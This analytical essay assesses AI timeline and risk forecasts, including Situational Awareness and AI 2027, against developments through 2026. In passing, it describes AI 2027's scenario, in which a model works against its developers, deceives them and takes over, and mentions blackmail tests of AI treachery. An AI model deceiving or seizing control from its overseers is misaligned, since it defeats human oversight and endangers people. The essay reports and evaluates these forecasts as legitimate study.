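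In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low.

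| Source | Stated chance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, to a journalist | 99.5% | That AI will kill the journalist |
| MIRI's leaders, 2025 | Over 90% | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
| Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat", with no date |
| Hinton, on what he would tell governments | 10% | Extinction within 20 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |

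These numbers are judgements, with no underlying model that a critic could check. Hinton's two answers differ by a factor of five. Superforecasters have given much lower figures in tournaments. Hubinger's estimate is somewhat credible because he works on the problem every day and was admitting that his own employer lacked a plan, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose his job. His estimate is one of the few with a deadline, but human survival to 2036 would be very weak evidence against a figure near 10%, because that figure already makes survival likely.

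### The pessimists' forecasting record

Yudkowsky's early predictions of dates were poor. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true, but the failed prediction is a good reason to distrust a figure like 99.5%. Yudkowsky has also made few predictions about the steps leading to AGI. When another researcher asked whether he had predicted, around 2008 to 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI, he replied that nothing much came to mind and that his theory did not require him to know.

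Yudkowsky's best-documented forecast came from an argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects change to be more gradual. Christiano thinks the world economy will double over four years before it ever doubles in one year. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, and has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they could settle sooner, and chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal at least 16%. They never quite agreed on the deadline. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*,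 Christiano explained that he had meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of that year. The difference hardly mattered, because AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on the question that the bet tested. But both expected the event not to happen. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The bet was about how quickly AI would improve, so it offers no evidence about whether a more capable AI would want people dead.

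## Situational Awareness: human-level AI by 2027 from trends in computing

Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when anyone will build a superintelligence, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a date for AGI, the step before it. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. Its first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is how he defines AGI. He thinks millions of automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

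His confidence varies. Near the end of the chapter he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", then warns that the error bars are large and that progress could stall. He gives no probability, so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score. He also has a financial stake in it, since his hedge fund has bet on the power generation that AGI would need (Fortune, 2026).

### Counting orders of magnitude

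Kurzweil extrapolated the price of hardware, while Aschenbrenner extrapolates effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. He counts an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation as a tenfold increase in computing power. He works in orders of magnitude so that he can add the gains instead of multiplying them.

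Aschenbrenner uses estimates that training compute rose 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another 10-fold to 100-fold increase. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

He then projects both trends forward. Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, slightly more than threefold, for a decade and a half. Algorithmic efficiency had improved at about the same rate. The best evidence for the second figure came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021, because the leading companies had stopped publishing what they knew about language models. The gain over four years, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

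$$(0.5 + 0.5) \times 4 = 4$$

That is a 10,000-fold increase, but his best guess is about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. Most of the difference comes from how he counts the years. He calls the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 four years, but it is four and three-quarters. His full range is three to six orders of magnitude, and at the bottom of that range the next jump in effective compute would be much smaller than the last one.

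Aschenbrenner leaves a further set of gains out of the sum. He calls them "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious handicaps. A raw language model is like a student who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. With little extra training, developers can let it reason step by step, give it tools, or have it check its own work. He cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-4's base model scored 5% on practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 20% with the further training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later improvements.

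Aschenbrenner expected the largest such gain to come from longer thinking. In 2024 a model could reason usefully for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He compared millions of tokens to months. In experiments on the board game Hex, about 16 times as much thinking could replace 10 times as much training, so 10,000 times as much thinking might replace about 1,000 times as much training. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning could teach models to think usefully for longer.

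This was a good guess. Three months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

### The step from computing to ability

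To get from this total amount of computing to AGI, Aschenbrenner needs a further assumption, that the next five orders of magnitude will raise ability by about as much as the previous five did. He likens the previous gain to a preschooler becoming a high-school student, and another gain of that size could produce the equivalent of a researcher.

Some evidence supports this. As effective compute grows, models' errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, and Aschenbrenner points out that scores on some coding problems have also risen predictably. But nobody knows what score on any of these curves would show that a model can do a researcher's job. Comparing models to children of different school ages doesn't help, because that scale has no unit of measurement, and he admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". On his trend, effective compute grows tenfold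 a year. If automating research needed eight orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 rather than five, AGI would arrive in about 2031.

AGI could arrive much later than 2027, because Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the trend in computing to last. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending hundreds of billions only once. He thinks a trillion-dollar cluster of chips is near the limit of what an economy can afford, so if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it "might be a long way out". He also worries about running out of training text, since repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. He sees a real chance that AI will stall at about the same level of importance as the internet.

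### His dated claims

Two people graded the essay on an online forum, one in March 2026 and the other in June. Both relied on Claude for much of the research and writing, and the June grader also runs a website that tracks the predictions, so their verdicts are more useful as collected evidence than as independent expert opinion.

| Claim | Date | Verdict in June 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
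|---|---|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at knowledge work | 2025 or 2026 | On track | True on many tests, but unreliable on long tasks |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | To end of 2027 | On track | Plausible, with more of the gain from algorithms |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | Behind | Anthropic, a smaller company, was at $68 billion |
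| Total AI investment passes $1 trillion a year | 2027 | On track | Hundreds of billions a year and rising |
| Open models find it much harder to compete | None | Wrong | Disputed |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | End of 2027 | Open | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open | No such project |
| An intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2029 | Too early to grade | Too early to grade |

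With thirteen months left in Aschenbrenner's forecast, AI is closer to fulfilling its central claim in engineering than in research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) reports that Claude was in charge of only 26% of the AI research and development measured in August by an experimental Anthropic index, and that it worked under human supervision.

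### Revenue, spending and power

Both graders thought revenue was well behind schedule. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner noted that OpenAI's annual revenue rate had doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. He wrote that if it reached $10 billion by early 2025 and a big technology company kept doubling it every six months, that company would reach $100 billion in "mid-2026". On those assumptions the date would be slightly later, in autumn 2026, because going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months.

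The best recent figures come from Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing. Financial Express reports revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, equivalent to annual rates of $46 billion and $68 billion. Another quarter of growth at the same percentage rate would bring the annual rate to about $100 billion by the end of the year. Situational Awareness named Google, Microsoft and Meta, not Anthropic, so Anthropic's accounts cannot settle the claim. They do suggest that its forecast of AI revenue was too early by months, rather than by the years sceptics might have expected.

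Growth may not continue at that rate. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose by 47%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

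The spending forecast has been more accurate. Aschenbrenner guessed that total AI investment would double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In October 2026 Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year, according to Exame, about twice its forecast for 2025, though not all of that is for AI. Anthropic alone has committed to $895 billion of future spending, almost all on computing. That total covers several years, so it can't be compared with his annual figures, but few people in 2024 would have expected it from a company of that size. Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup this spending.

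Individual data centres are growing more slowly than he expected. He projected that the power drawn by a training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from one gigawatt in about 2026 to ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030. A hundred gigawatts is more than a fifth of American electricity production. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power drawn by the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about fivefold every two years. The first large cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI drew roughly 150 megawatts in July 2024. Growing from there at Epoch's rate, the largest site would pass one gigawatt in late 2026, close to his date, but would not reach ten until 2029 or a hundred until 2032.

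Aschenbrenner was right that companies would turn to natural gas for power despite their climate pledges. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for one planned site in Louisiana. Aschenbrenner urged America not to build its AI data centres in the Middle East, but developers are building one in the United Arab Emirates that could eventually draw five gigawatts.

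### Have open models faded?

Anyone can download and run an open model, while companies keep closed models on their own computers. Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to keep their best ideas secret, so that open source would "have a much harder time competing". The June grader marked this prediction as the essay's one clear failure. The Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were then about three to six months behind the best closed models and cost a fraction as much to use. DeepSeek had also made real advances in model design.

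Other forum members thought the verdict too harsh. The best models are still closed, and investors are putting a lot of money into the companies that make them. "Fade" was also the grader's word, which is stronger than what Aschenbrenner wrote in that chapter.

Open models also owe some of their success to closed ones. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or copy methods that a competitor has already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. The estimate covers Chinese companies in general, but they make the leading open models.

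The sentence about competing is therefore at least half right. But the essay's strategy also required a lasting advantage over China, which Aschenbrenner thought America would have if it guarded trained models and algorithms as national secrets. Secrecy only delays a competitor who can download something nearly as good half a year later, and so far this part of the argument has failed. It could still prove right if he is right about the intelligence explosion, because if researchers made a decade of progress in a year, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

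### Computing power or better algorithms?

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures that bear directly on Aschenbrenner's method. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains in ability had come mostly from algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

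That is far below Aschenbrenner's trend for physical computing power. He put GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from March 2023 to mid-2026 multiplies this by about 42, to at least 3.4 × 10²⁶. Most Claude models used less than a third of even this lower bound. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and that future ones would be "much bigger", according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. More than a year later, most of Anthropic's models were still below 10²⁶ operations.

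Kaplan's figures cover one company, and "most" allows exceptions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Anthropic's Mythos model cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. Some of the progress in 2026 may therefore have come from scale.

Kaplan also compared ability with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. This loss falls smoothly as compute grows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning had raised o3's score more than better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's.

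More recent data support the same conclusion. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of ability have not sped up correspondingly. Researchers disagree about why, but the mismatch at least fits poorly with the assumption that each step along the curve brings a similar gain in ability.

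Aschenbrenner had partly allowed for this. He counted reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason as unhobbling, and he wrote that algorithmic progress of all kinds might be "a majority of the gains". *My picture of the present in AI* puts the algorithmic share at perhaps 60 to 80%. If the rest comes from physical computing power growing at half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms must contribute between 0.75 and 2 orders of magnitude a year, well above the 0.5 in his estimate. So he was largely right about how capable the models would be by 2026, but gave too much weight to the size of training runs.

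The two causes are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a new design saves only about 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Part of that gain comes from the algorithm and part from having enough computing power for the large run. Companies also need computing power to test new ideas and to serve customers, so Anthropic can train fairly small models and still commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

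If algorithms matter most, the date of 2027 is less secure than a straight trend line suggests, because companies can't schedule major new ideas the way they can order chips years ahead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from two events: the switch to the Transformer, a new network design, in 2017 and 2018, and the correction in 2022 of a mistake about how to balance a model's size against its training data. The faster progress since 2024 may have a similar explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suspects that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning.

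## AI 2027 and the earlier scenario by its lead author

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, also arrived at 2027, but by writing a story rather than adding up trends as Aschenbrenner did. He describes what he finds most plausible for the coming year, then assumes it happened and asks what would follow in the next. He has published two long scenarios written this way, "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021 and *AI 2027*, with four co-authors, in April 2025. The period covered by the 2021 essay is now over, so that essay is the best test of the method.

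### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The essay came out fifteen months before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo reasoned that once models could predict text well, companies would train them to hold conversations, then have them write "notes to self" before answering, and then have several models delegate work to one another and check the results. He called such teams "bureaucracies", and developers now call them agent frameworks. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him year by year and judged it "frighteningly accurate".

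Much of the scenario happened on time. He predicted that AI companies would earn back training costs of over $100 million in 2023, and OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded $2 billion by the end of that year. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger than about making them work longer before answering. He also expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, then argue over the confusing results. This is a fair description of the blackmail tests of 2025. For 2026, he predicted capable AI assistants, hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users and no economic growth due to AI. His estimate of chatbot users was too low.

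His biggest miss was propaganda. In the essay, partisan AIs, automated censorship and online filter bubbles spread from 2024, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. Nothing like that happened. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong", though he said only the platforms and bot farm operators could measure the effect. He foresaw the struggle between the United States and China over chip restrictions but put it in 2024, two years late. He also thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, because he overestimated how quickly companies could open new factories. And he expected agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, whereas companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

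Kokotajlo was much better at predicting what the technology would be able to do than at predicting what governments, political movements and chip factories would do. This matters for *AI 2027* because much of its plot concerns governments.

It is harder to say how much trust Kokotajlo has earned with the essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Scott Alexander, who runs that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, but Collier, who calls herself a moderate by instinct, came to much the same view. But people remember the essay because it did well, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that did badly. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky with the exact years. He also points out that *AI 2027* should be harder to get right because, although it covers a shorter period,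 it includes many more changes in technology, among them new kinds of AI design and an intelligence explosion.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025, the company sells agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It then concentrates on AI that can help with AI research, because whoever automates the most research will move fastest. By the end of 2026, AI has nearly doubled the speed of OpenBrain's software research.

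In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that can do all the programming its best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply. Coding comes first because a computer can check whether a program works, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of programming tasks and reward each success. Once code is cheap, progress depends on choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. By September, the company's newest model is better than humans at that too. Each model now helps build the next, and OpenBrain reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

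AI 2027 splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one, the company carries on and nearly everyone dies. In the other, it slows down and goes back to a model it can understand better. The scenario's forecast of fast progress doesn't depend on either ending.

### The most likely year and the median

The authors' most likely single year was 2027, but their medians were later because their forecasts had long tails. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year would be 2027, but her median would be the end of 2029.

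In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said the forecast for AI that codes autonomously had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that such articles compared an old most-likely year with the output of a new model. The model was also using Eli Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's.

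Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both use a demanding definition of AGI, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. So the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they exaggerated how far Kokotajlo's had moved. The authors concede that they had not displayed their medians very prominently, and the year in the scenario's title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for their median.

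### How the authors graded it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) is the authors' own check of their predictions for 2025. For each quantitative prediction, it compares the pace of actual progress with the scenario's, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall pace was between 58% and 66%, depending on the averaging method.

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
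|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was already 72% when AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 percentage points, but the actual gain was 2.5, about a fifth of that. Respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025 also overestimated the gain, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year, when the result was 81%.

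The authors thought most of their descriptive predictions had held up. Agents that could order a meal or book a trip did appear in mid-2025, and few people used them. The authors admit that some of these predictions were easy. For example, companies were already writing documents to specify their models' behaviour when the scenario appeared.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their biggest numerical error was predicting that the public would attach more importance to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. In the scenario, China's government also brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but there was no sign of this. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader was more accurate.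 One index showed a gap of about four months, though they suspect the real gap was larger.

Part of the rise from February to August may come from a change in which predictions they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one for SWE-bench that had been far off, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. Removing predictions whose dates had passed made sense because they wanted to know the current pace, but the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

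### Turning a pace into a date

The scenario reaches its superhuman coder 23 months after publication. If events move at a fraction $p$ of the scenario's speed, the wait becomes

$$\text{months} = \frac{23}{p}$$

At 65% that is about 35 months, or March 2028. At 75% it is about 31 months, or November 2027.

Lifland and his co-authors give an earlier date, mid-2027, if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace. This is apparently because their date is for an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They describe this as somewhat easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. A mid-2027 date at that pace implies that the scenario itself reaches this point after about 20 months, around December 2026.

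| Pace | Superhuman coder (23 months in the scenario) | Automated coder (about 20 months) | Authors' date for an automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | June 2028 | January 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 75% | November 2027 | June 2027 | Mid-2027 |

The conversion assumes that the scenario is right about what will happen and wrong only about how fast. If AI never becomes good enough to take over research, allowing more time won't make the prediction correct. The conversion also assumes a constant pace, but in February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate for the start of the rapid phase from late 2027 to mid-2028.

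### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecast has changed less since late 2020 than the headlines suggest. His median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020, and it stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. Lifland's forecast changed more than that, from 2060 to the early 2030s.

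AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. This was in large part because the group now expected less of the scenario's central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, before that point.

Three months later they reversed course. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder up from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

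The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They meant an AI so good that a company would rather have only that AI than the world's best human researchers without AI. The group put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

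The size of this change shows how easily new evidence can move the dates, though revising a forecast in response to evidence is good practice. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, the authors' most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They could not settle on an explanation for the error.

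### Time horizons

Much of the authors' earlier modelling relied on time horizons. METR measures these by recording how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then having an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI succeeds less often on longer tasks. Its 80% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The authors extrapolated the growth of this horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder.

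The AI 2027 team shared a graph whose curve did not represent what their model typically predicted, and they conceded this after an outside critic pointed it out. The error considerably affects how the forecast is graded. By February 2026, coding time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model. Readers who had seen only the graph would have concluded that progress was well behind schedule.

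A deeper problem, which the authors acknowledge, is that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of human work to one, because the latest Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he believed, that judgement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

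The kind of task also matters a lot. The original model, when set to match the scenario's speed, predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra was 70 minutes, roughly a hundredth of that. Yet Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the same date AIs would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the work needs few new ideas and a computer can easily check the result.

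Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks mislead because tests that a machine can mark leave out the messiness of ordinary work. He compares the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI, and finds that horizons on real tasks are much shorter than forecast and grow more slowly. At OpenAI, the gap between real tasks and the *AI 2027* curve widened from June to October 2026. His argument is strong against treating a benchmark horizon as a measure of what an AI can do in an office, but weaker against the scenario as a whole, because AI research involves an unusual amount of work that computers can check. He also had little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

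### The critics' case

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University with a long record of sceptical predictions, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. That describes its form accurately, and Kokotajlo defends the form by saying that writing out each step exposes gaps in a story and sometimes shows that an idea that sounded crazy holds together. Being fiction is not a reason to ignore the forecast, because the story contains numbers that turned out to be roughly right or measurably wrong. But those numbers test only the early part of the story. Nothing that has happened by December 2026 can confirm the part where an AI deceives its makers and takes over.

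Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert, made a more specific objection in the same article. He said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. The authors could accept much of this, because in their story the decisive steps happen inside one company, before most of the economy has changed.

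The authors graded their own predictions, which is an obvious weakness. They chose which predictions to score, estimated some of the outcomes and decided how to combine them. Seven of the 15 predictions in February concerned computing power. Counting all 15 equally would have produced an average of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors instead averaged by category, which gave the lower figures they published. The result therefore depends on the method, though the authors did not choose the most flattering one.

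Second Thoughts criticized the weighting for the opposite reason. AI 2027's authors themselves estimated that the speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. Second Thoughts argued that the total looked respectable because most of the other measures had little to do with what AI can accomplish in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. That seems to be right, since the scenario gives its leading company annual revenue of $55 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. But revenue shows that customers find AI useful, not that AI is taking over research. For most of 2026, the critics therefore had the better argument about the speed-up of AI research, which is the measure that matters most to the scenario's plot.

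### Does AI speed up AI research?

The date of an automated coder depends heavily on how much AI already helps. In August, Lifland and his co-authors offered a simple model. Let $U$ be the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, so that $U = 1$ means no help. If $U - 1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time until $U$ reaches the level of an automated coder, $U_{AC}$, is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

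Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. With these values, the target would be reached in 21 months, in May 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.2, the date would be a year later. If the doubling time were three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

Controlled experiments support the low figures. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A later METR study found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these estimates were too low, because developers who relied on AI were less willing to take part in a study that would sometimes forbid it.

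Staff surveys give far higher numbers. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up in coding in April 2026. By the autumn, those using its most capable unreleased model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The trial is a good reason to discount such figures, but they have risen very quickly, and employees would have to be exaggerating more each month for the trend to be an illusion. Epoch AI also found signs of a growing speed-up when it used data on output to estimate how long the work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would have taken without AI. But it relied on language models for the estimates and had no comparison group working without AI.

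A programmer who produces eight times as much code does not do eight times as much research. METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to show why. If researchers spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and AI multiplies their code by $M$ without helping with anything else, their research output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code yields $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times as much research. If they spend 30% of their time coding, it yields about 1.9 times as much. The company's progress may not speed up by the same factor, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

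METR published its most important evidence on 5 November, after its staff had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's index of ability, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's team used a speed-up of about 1.7, which is 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9.

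The team estimates that this puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026, but that figure isn't directly comparable with METR's. It covers only software research, while METR's covers all progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs. If software contributes half of progress, as in Aschenbrenner's calculation, a software speed-up of 1.9 raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.45. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would require a software speed-up of 2.4.

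The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. If the figure were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would contribute a speed-up of only 1.24. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI helps. He explained that the missing details could show competitors how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which has led critics to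 question whether it can act as a check on the company.

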